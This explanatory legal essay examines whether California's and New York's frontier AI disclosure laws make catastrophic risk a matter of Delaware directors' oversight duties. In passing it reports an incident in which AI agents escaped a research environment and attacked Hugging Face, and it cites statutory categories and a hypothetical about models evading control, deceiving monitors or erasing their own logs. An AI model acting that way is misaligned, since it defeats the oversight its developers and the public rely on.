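# Do frontier AI disclosure laws make catastrophic risk itself a compliance matter for company boards?

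## What is a director answerable for when a company takes risks?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework (the developer's own protocols for managing catastrophic risks), report to the state, and avoid false statements about those risks. Neither law limits how much catastrophic risk a developer may take. The penalties fall on the company, but the directors who run it can sometimes owe money personally if they fail to oversee its compliance with the law. Whether directors are answerable only for overseeing these disclosure duties, or also for overseeing the catastrophic risks themselves, depends on company law that is much older than either statute and comes mostly from Delaware.

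Many of the largest American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about directors' duties. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries, hears most of these cases, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### Bad decisions and bad faith

Companies exist partly to take risks, and Delaware law gives directors a lot of room to misjudge them. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor William Allen (1996) wrote that a judge may find a board's decision anything from "stupid" to "irrational" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, so long as they reached it by a rational process or in a good faith effort to serve the company. Lawyers call this deference the business judgment rule. Allen reasoned that shareholders can spread their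 money over many companies, so they can let each one take more risk than a prudent individual would, and that directors who feared paying for losses personally would choose overly cautious projects. This argument doesn't account for losses to people who hold no shares, which is a problem when the risk comes from a dangerous AI model.

Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to act prudently. They breach it only through gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Even then, directors rarely pay anything, because section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company include a clause in its charter, its founding document, that frees them from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The state legislature added the section in 1986, during a crisis in the market for directors'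 liability insurance, and most large companies have since adopted such a clause.

The clause cannot excuse a breach of the duty of loyalty, an act not in good faith, a knowing violation of law, or a deal from which the director took an improper personal benefit. For a director who made no private profit, protection therefore usually depends on not having acted in bad faith, which means knowingly disregarding a duty.

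If an AI developer's directors study a model's safety tests and approve its release out of mistaken optimism, the business judgment rule protects them. If they approve it in five minutes without opening the test report, they may well have been grossly negligent, but the charter clause will probably save them from paying damages. Their position changes if the head of safety has told them in writing that the company is breaking a safety statute and they set the memo aside for a year, because they are then knowingly ignoring a duty.

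### A suit that belongs to the company

When directors harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and its directors normally decide whether it sues. A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Any recovery goes to the company.

A derivative suit can recover what a disaster costs the company, such as fines, settlements and legal fees. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack can't bring one unless they own shares, and even then any money recovered would go to the company. Victims have to seek compensation under other law.

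A shareholder also cannot simply take over the company's claim. Under the Court of Chancery's *Rule 23.1. Derivative Actions for Entities with Separate Legal Existence* (2025), the complaint must state "with particularity" what the shareholder did to get the company to act, or why the shareholder did not try. Shareholders who did not ask the board to act have to argue that asking would have been futile because the board could not have considered the request impartially.

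The Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) set the present test for futility. A judge goes through the board one director at a time and asks whether that director

- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims, or
- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

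The shareholder may go ahead if the answer to any of these is yes for at least half the board.

That case shows how a charter clause can help defeat a suit over directors' carelessness. Facebook had spent more than $20 million defending a class action over a plan to reorganise its shares, and had paid the other side's lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund sued to recover the money from the directors who had approved the plan. To proceed, it had to show that at least five of Facebook's nine directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. Facebook did not dispute this for three of them, including Mark Zuckerberg. Alleging carelessness did not disqualify any others, because Facebook's charter excused breaches of the duty of care. The court reasoned that a careless director therefore faced no substantial likelihood of liability and could still decide fairly. The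 fund also failed to show that the remaining directors were beholden to Zuckerberg, so the case ended.

A shareholder who complains of poor oversight, and who cannot point to directors with a private interest in the outcome, must therefore set out detailed facts suggesting bad faith by half the board. The shareholder must do this before discovery, the stage at which a defendant has to hand over internal documents. Shareholders can ask to inspect some company records first, but much depends on what was written down. Sarah Abrams, an insurance executive, predicted in October 2025 that SB 53 would help plaintiffs find such facts, since its published documents and whistleblower protections could leave a paper trail of internal complaints. Her prediction is plausible, but no ruling yet supports it.

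### The Caremark claim

The claim at issue here, a Caremark claim, is named after Allen's 1996 opinion. Caremark was a health care company whose patients often paid through the federal health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law barred it from paying for referrals of those patients, but it had consulting and research contracts with doctors who prescribed its products. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone that Caremark sold. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors to recover that sum.

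They recovered none of it. The settlement before Allen consisted of a new compliance committee and promises about future conduct, which he did not find very significant. He approved it anyway because the claims were so weak that he saw a "very low probability" that a court would find any breach. Lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were lawful, and the company had written policies, internal audits and an ethics hotline.

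Allen's account of the duty has lasted. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Allen refused to read this as permission to stay uninformed. He held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that gives the board what it needs in time. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment, but failing to try could, at least in theory, make directors liable for "losses caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards".

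The reporting system Allen described should give the board information about both the company's business performance and its compliance with law, but the liability he mentioned was only for losses from breaking the law. Much of the disagreement over the AI statutes stems from that difference.

Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so a charter clause could have eliminated directors' liability for failing at it. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court moved oversight to the duty of loyalty, where charter clauses cannot eliminate that liability. A Caremark claim today alleges that directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing, in bad faith, to oversee the company.

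A shareholder can bring two kinds of oversight claim. In an information-systems claim, the shareholder alleges that the board made no good faith effort to have a board-level reporting system. In a red-flags claim, the shareholder alleges that the system existed and produced warnings, which the directors knowingly ignored. A red flag is a warning that reached the directors and was clear enough that ignoring it suggests bad faith. A single missed memo is seldom enough. The shareholder has to plead facts from which a judge could infer that the directors knew of evidence of misconduct, that they consciously did nothing, and that their inaction was "sustained, systematic, or striking" enough to amount to bad faith.

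A board that knowingly violates the law commits a different wrong from one that fails in its oversight. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 abstract on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, lists the two as distinct forms of corporate bad faith. An AI developer's board could in principle order a release that it knows to be unlawful, and a shareholder would then not need to show that the board's reporting system was poor.

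Allen called the oversight theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and the record since then supports him. In September 2026, Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion suit by Meta's shareholders was perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company director to reach trial. That trial opened on July 16, 2025, almost three decades after Allen's opinion, and the parties settled the next day. As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about the oversight of AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

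### Officers

The executives who run a company day to day owe a duty of oversight similar to that of directors, who meet a few times a year and see far less. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, refused to dismiss a claim against the company's global head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring years of warnings about sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. According to *Delaware court holds that corporate officers have a duty of oversight* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Covington, this was the first time a Delaware court had explicitly recognised such a duty for officers.

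An officer's duty generally covers only the officer's own area. Within it, the officer must make a good faith effort to set up information systems and deal with red flags or report them upward. But an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it because it concerns another department. The charter clause also protects officers less, since in a derivative suit it cannot shield them even from a claim of gross negligence. This matters less for oversight claims, because Laster required proof that officers, too, acted in bad faith.

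At an AI company, the rule would cover the people closest to the models. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a commentary on AI systems that rewrite their own code or training, applies it to the chief technology officer and the chief AI officer. Its example of a red flag is an internal report, never passed on to the board's risk committee, that a system has begun erasing its own logs. Extending the rule this way is the commentator's inference from *McDonald's*, though a modest one.

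### Which developers answer to Delaware law

Anthropic is the clearest case. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives Delaware as its state of incorporation. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering had closed, so it also has many new shareholders who could sue. Delaware generally lets shareholders sue derivatively only over events that happened while they held shares, so people who bought in the offering would have trouble challenging what the board did last spring.

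OpenAI reorganised its business as a Delaware company in October 2025. It has no plans to list its shares until next year (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), but shareholders of a private company can also bring derivative suits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The pledge does not give the public a right to sue, since under Delaware's statute directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

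Google set up its parent company, Alphabet, as a Delaware corporation in 2015. Meta was a Delaware corporation in 2021, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided the pension fund's case. It probably still is, since the CLS Blue Sky Blog carried a headline in November 2026 about a Delaware fiduciary duty challenge to Meta's plan for raising AI capital.

SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, is the exception because it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. It sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its shareholders would have to sue under Texas law, where a Delaware ruling could be persuasive but would not be binding. Any of the other companies could also reincorporate in Texas, so a plaintiff would need to check the company's charter before relying on *Caremark*.

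### A disaster with the paperwork in order

Suppose a Delaware developer, large enough for both statutes to cover it, publishes its safety framework, files every required report on time and makes no false statement. Its model then helps cause a disaster that kills more than 50 people. A customer might use the model to plan an attack on a city's water supply (misuse), or the model might escape the company's control and cause the disaster while pursuing a goal its developer never intended (misalignment). The company pays out billions, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit against the directors. The board's minutes show that they tracked the filing deadlines closely but hardly ever asked whether the safeguards worked.

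Did the directors neglect a legal duty, or only take a business risk that turned out terribly? The statutes can be read in three ways.

On the narrow reading, Caremark exposure attaches only to the documents, reports and statements that the statutes require.

On the intermediate reading, directors' oversight duty also covers the underlying risk, to the extent that the developer has committed in its own framework to controlling it. Both statutes require the developer to follow that framework.

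On the broad reading, the statutes make all catastrophic risk a matter of legal compliance for the board, regardless of the commitments in the framework.

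## What do the California and New York laws require of AI developers?

Most of the duties in both statutes concern documents, which makes the narrow reading look natural. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten one, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026. The rewrite copies long passages from California's law almost word for word.

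Besides publishing, reporting and avoiding false statements, a developer must follow its own safety framework, a duty that some summaries of the laws omit.

### Which developers and which dangers

Both statutes cover developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only builds products on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

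The two laws share a fairly narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
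- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping someone build a weapon is misuse, and evading the developer's control is misalignment. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person directed the model to attack the target.

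Many harms fall outside this definition. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to hurt themselves in separate conversations would not meet the single-incident test. Harm from information that a model gives out doesn't count if people could get much the same information from a source other than an AI model. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, so a scandal could cost a developer's shareholders billions without being a catastrophe under either law.

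### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to cover ten topics, which are, in shortened form:

1. how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice
2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk
3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments
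4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. when and how it updates the framework
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
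9. the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens
10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it could set a threshold too high for any of its planned models to reach. It must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken the framework, but within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new version with a justification.

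California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A sentence like "we involve outside experts where appropriate" arguably describes an approach, but it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how a company handles outside evaluation. Such an account would presumably cover who the evaluators are, what access they get and at what stage. If New York's regulator insists on that much detail, developers that use one framework for the whole country will probably write it to New York's standard, and so make more commitments that they could break.

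The other public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. Developers can include all this in the system card or model card they release with the model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

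### What developers must report to the state

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, though it can still be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI maintains that it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

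Both statutes require a large frontier developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the other schedule and tells the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that made none might have nothing to send, although its framework would probably have committed it to making some.

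Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- someone steals a model's weights, or gains access to them or alters them without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

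Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred in New York. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If an equivalent federal reporting rule is created, either state may let developers follow it instead.

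New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the section gives the regulator no power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees the developer owes.

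### What developers must not say

Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. They also prohibit large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. These bans cover statements of every kind, so a blog post or an interview could violate them.

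A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by its models to escape, but its only evidence is an old test of a much weaker model. The company could owe a penalty even if its executives sincerely believe the claim.

However, a developer that truthfully called its model very dangerous would comply with the ban on false statements, even if it did nothing to reduce the danger.

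### The duty to keep to the framework

One sentence in each statute does govern the developer's conduct. Section 22757.12(a) of California's code and section 1421 of New York's require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The duties to implement the framework and comply with it continue after the company has published it.

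The framework-compliance duty requires a developer to do what its own framework commits it to do. Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the developer skips the test on one model to meet a launch date. The developer has broken the law, even though it posted the framework on its website and did not claim in its transparency report to have run the test. The intermediate reading depends on this duty.

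The operative text of both laws requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, but this duty is easy to miss. The official digest at the head of SB 53 mentions writing, implementing and publishing the framework but not complying with it. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the New York requirement as an obligation to publish.

California also prohibits frontier developers from retaliating when employees who work on safety risks report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large frontier developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

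### Penalties and who can seek them

Both statutes have the same four grounds for a penalty. A large frontier developer is liable if it

- fails to publish, or send to the state, a required document that meets the law's requirements,
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement,
- fails to report an incident, or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The state can penalize a developer for failing to comply with its framework, without also proving that a document was defective or a statement was false. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but neither law's list of penalties mentions these developers.

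In California, the penalty for each violation depends on its severity and is capped at $1 million. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Neither legislature defined what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a developer that skips the same promised test on ten models has committed one violation or ten.

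Only the attorney general can sue for California's penalty, although employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases. In New York, too, the attorney general sues for the main penalties. According to the New York State Senate, nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right of action, so victims of a violation cannot sue under it. That would probably not bar a shareholder's derivative suit, because the suit would rest on directors' duties under Delaware law, not on the Act.

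New York's regulator has broader powers than California's. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Cooley points out that the agency in charge of SB 53 has no similar power.

Governor Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But the examples in the rulemaking section all concern information, such as details of past incidents or copies of frameworks. A developer subject to a kill switch rule would have a good argument that the office had exceeded its authority, and the state might need a new statute to require one.

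### Enforcement by December 2026

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but California appears not to have collected any penalty under it. Outsiders have little way to tell how well developers comply, because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised overview of incidents each year.

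California's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies on laws other than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The cover of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

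*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack by AI agents, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that a mistake. The gap is probably due largely to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Unless the attack caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's threshold, only the category for deceptive models could apply. That category requires deception aimed at the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether agents breaking out of a test environment would qualify.

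OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework might have applied anyway. The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI's testing in July departed from its commitments on that risk, the company could owe a penalty even if the attack injured nobody. No court has yet decided whether the testing departed from those commitments.

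In November, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's regulator opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a new enforcement unit, for which she was still hiring (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Federal law could displace both statutes. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the White House wants Congress to override such laws. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November (Barmann's 2026 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

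### What lawmakers took out

Lawmakers in both states had tried to go further. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In July 2025 Wiener drew on the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency bill. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported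 that this bill was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York did enact a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and publish a redacted audit report. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

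Hochul had signed on the condition that legislators amend the Act. In her signing memorandum, which DWT quotes, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments removed the deployment ban, the audits and a section protecting staff who report dangers, and cut the penalties by 90%.

The deployment ban would have made it illegal in itself to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, so directors overseeing legal compliance would have had to ask how dangerous the model was. Legislators deleted this limit on risk when they amended the Act, which is fairly strong evidence against the broad reading, at least in New York. California's history is weaker evidence, because the governor rejected a bill that the legislature had passed. Neither history counts much against the intermediate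 reading, since under both final texts a developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework.

Illinois has since adopted the audits that New York dropped. Its law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies from 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

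### "Taking due care"

Both statutes open with legislative findings, including one that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The California Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, "but" that safety would depend in part on this care. New York's legislators changed the "but" to "and". California's version reads more like an admission that transparency will not be enough.

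Findings explain why a legislature acted and can help a court interpret an unclear provision. They don't create duties by themselves, and a lack of due care is not a ground for a penalty. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A plaintiff could try to combine that instruction with the finding, but the purpose stated in the finding is transparency.

A developer could therefore publish a framework with modest commitments, keep all of them, report honestly that its new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and release the model anyway without facing a penalty under either statute. A shareholder could cite the legislative finding to show that legislators expected developers to be more careful, but would need another source of law to make that expectation a duty.

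## Does Delaware law make boards answer for dangers that no law forbids?

That other source of law might be Delaware's own. If directors must oversee any danger grave enough to ruin their company, whether or not a statute covers it, then catastrophic AI risk was the board's responsibility before California and New York passed their laws. Delaware judges have mostly refused to impose that duty for business risk, meaning a danger of loss that a company may lawfully choose to run. Their rulings are less clear in cases where the company's product killed people.

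### Lawful gambles

The leading case on business risk arose after Citigroup lost billions of dollars in the financial crisis on investments tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Its shareholders brought a Caremark claim, arguing that the directors had ignored obvious warnings such as the collapse of other subprime lenders. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in 2009. Another Delaware judge, Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, still relied on Chandler's reasoning that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight" to determine whether directors evaluated a risk properly.

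Suppose a bank makes an investment with a 95% chance of a good profit and a 5% chance of a heavy loss. That may well be a sensible bet, but shareholders will sue only if the loss happens. The judge will then read the warnings knowing that they came true, and will probably never see the warnings about investments that turned out fine. Chandler thought that judges who allowed such claims would end up reviewing the wisdom of business decisions, which the business judgment rule bars.

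This problem is smaller when a company breaks the law. Directors have no discretion to make the company act unlawfully, even if the profits would exceed the fines, so a judge needn't ask whether breaking the law was a good business decision.

Goldman Sachs's shareholders complained that the bank's pay practices rewarded employees for gambling with shareholders' money, and that the board failed to monitor the results. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in 2011. He noted that the Court of Chancery had never decided whether directors' oversight duties include monitoring business risk, and he left the question open. But he said that such a duty, if it exists, can't require a judge to decide how much risk was appropriate. Under that reasoning, shareholders might win if they showed that a board never considered a business risk, but not if they showed that it considered the risk and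 accepted too much.

Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights drew the line more explicitly in 2019, in a case about Clovis Oncology, a small drug company with one especially promising medicine, for lung cancer. The rules of its clinical trial, which federal regulations backed, required it to count only patients whose improvement a later scan had confirmed. The shareholders alleged that managers also counted unconfirmed cases, which made the drug look more effective, and that the directors saw the signs and did nothing. Slights let the claim proceed. He distinguished overseeing "business risk that is inherent in its business plan" from overseeing "compliance with positive law", which means binding legal rules such as statutes and regulations. The claim fell under legal compliance because it concerned how the company counted its results, rather than the business risk that the drug wouldn't work.

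Most of the later cases in Skadden's *Caremark Developments* follow this division. The Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of ProAssurance, an insurer that had set aside too little money to pay its customers' claims. The Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit in which shareholders of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, accused its directors of overseeing compliance in form only while the company evaded its legal duty to monitor suspicious opioid orders.

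Business risks and legal compliance risks differ less sharply than the court in *ProAssurance* suggested when it called the first "shades of gray" and the second "black and white". Caremark paid large sums over contracts that its lawyers had called lawful, and some business risks are obvious. The *ProAssurance* court did allow that, in an "extreme hypothetical", directors who failed to monitor business risk could be liable for bad faith. It took this possibility from a 2022 decision about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, but the court in that case also noted that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability for business risk alone.

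The court took the same approach in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026). According to Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, B. Riley, a financial services company, helped take a large franchise business private. Months later, the principal of that business was implicated in a fraud at another firm. B. Riley wrote down much of its investment, and a shareholder sued the directors. The warning signs in the complaint included falling financial projections, debt downgrades and doubts about the collateral for a loan. The court held that these were signs of ordinary business risk, not of anything illegal. It also refused to make boards responsible for detecting fraud at outside companies, even those with close financial ties to their own.

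### Ice cream and planes

Citigroup and B. Riley lost money, but in 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak from ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The company recalled all its products, and a shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued its directors and officers.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) revived the suit after a lower court had dismissed it. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and he described food safety as "mission critical" for it. Judges have since used the term for a risk so central to the business that they expect the board itself to monitor it. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no process for discussing food safety as a full board or for hearing about safety reports from managers. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some of the plants, but Skadden (2019) notes that the minutes of board meetings showed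 "no board-level discussion" of those results.

The directors' best answer was that Blue Bell did have food safety measures. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company had its own testing programme, hired an outside laboratory and an auditor, and was supervised by federal and state regulators. Managers also reported to the board on operations every month. Strine was not persuaded. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, that directors of a company in a highly regulated industry could still have acted in bad faith even if the company had "complied with some of the applicable regulations". Routine rules about running a plant mostly concern managers, so following them doesn't show that the board was paying attention.

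Strine decided only that the suit could continue. It took almost seven more years to reach trial, partly because a special committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the claims and decided to pursue them itself, then handed the case back to Marchand's estate (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026)). The trial opened in February 2026. A vice president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products anyway (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders had regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board kept detailed minutes of its monthly meetings.

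The hearings ended in late March. An analyst at Bloomberg Law thought a result in the directors' favour "highly probable" because bad faith is hard to prove, though the directors' testimony about reporting and monitoring had surprised the court (Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026)). The court does not appear to have published its decision by early December. When it does, it may have to say what a board must do about a mission-critical danger. Earlier rulings mostly left this to inference because they tested only whether complaints were detailed enough.

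The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) extended the mission-critical idea from food safety to aviation safety. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people. Morgan Zurn, then a vice chancellor, let most of the shareholders' suit go ahead because they had alleged that the board had no committee responsible for plane safety, received no regular reports on it, and failed to respond properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes (Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims*). Federal regulators had certified the plane, but Zurn reasoned, as Strine had about Blue Bell's food regulations, that a product can satisfy regulators on its face even if the board has not done its own job.

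The Boeing case ended in a settlement that paid the company $237.5 million and committed it to a new board committee on aerospace safety, among other reforms. Oversight claims about physical safety can therefore lead to large settlements even when no judge finds a director liable.

### Safety, or the rules about safety?

It's not obvious whether these boards had failed to monitor safety itself or compliance with safety regulation. If it was safety itself, the reasoning might also apply to an AI model that nobody regulates. Otherwise, it would apply only as far as some law governs the model.

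Several passages in Delaware opinions support the view that boards must oversee safety itself. Strine let the Blue Bell claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that "no board-level system of monitoring or reporting on food safety existed", and he did not limit this to reporting on food safety regulations. If the board had only needed to oversee legal compliance, Blue Bell's partial compliance should have helped the directors more than it did. In the first Boeing case, Zurn wrote of directors turning a blind eye to a red flag "representing airplane safety problems", according to a JD Supra article. Delaware judges also sometimes describe a red flag as a warning that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and "otherwise" seems to include disasters that involve no illegality.

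Other passages, however, tie the board's duty to legal compliance. Strine described it as a duty to monitor "central compliance risks", and he said that Blue Bell had followed *some* of the applicable regulations, which implies that it may have broken others. Four months later, in *Clovis*, Slights took *Marchand* to mean that directors must be especially rigorous where outside regulations govern the company's mission-critical operations. And in a 2024 decision about the credit bureau TransUnion, the Court of Chancery said that directors are liable only for ignoring "legal violations so obvious and material" that doing nothing about them shows bad faith, which would exclude a disaster that broke no law.

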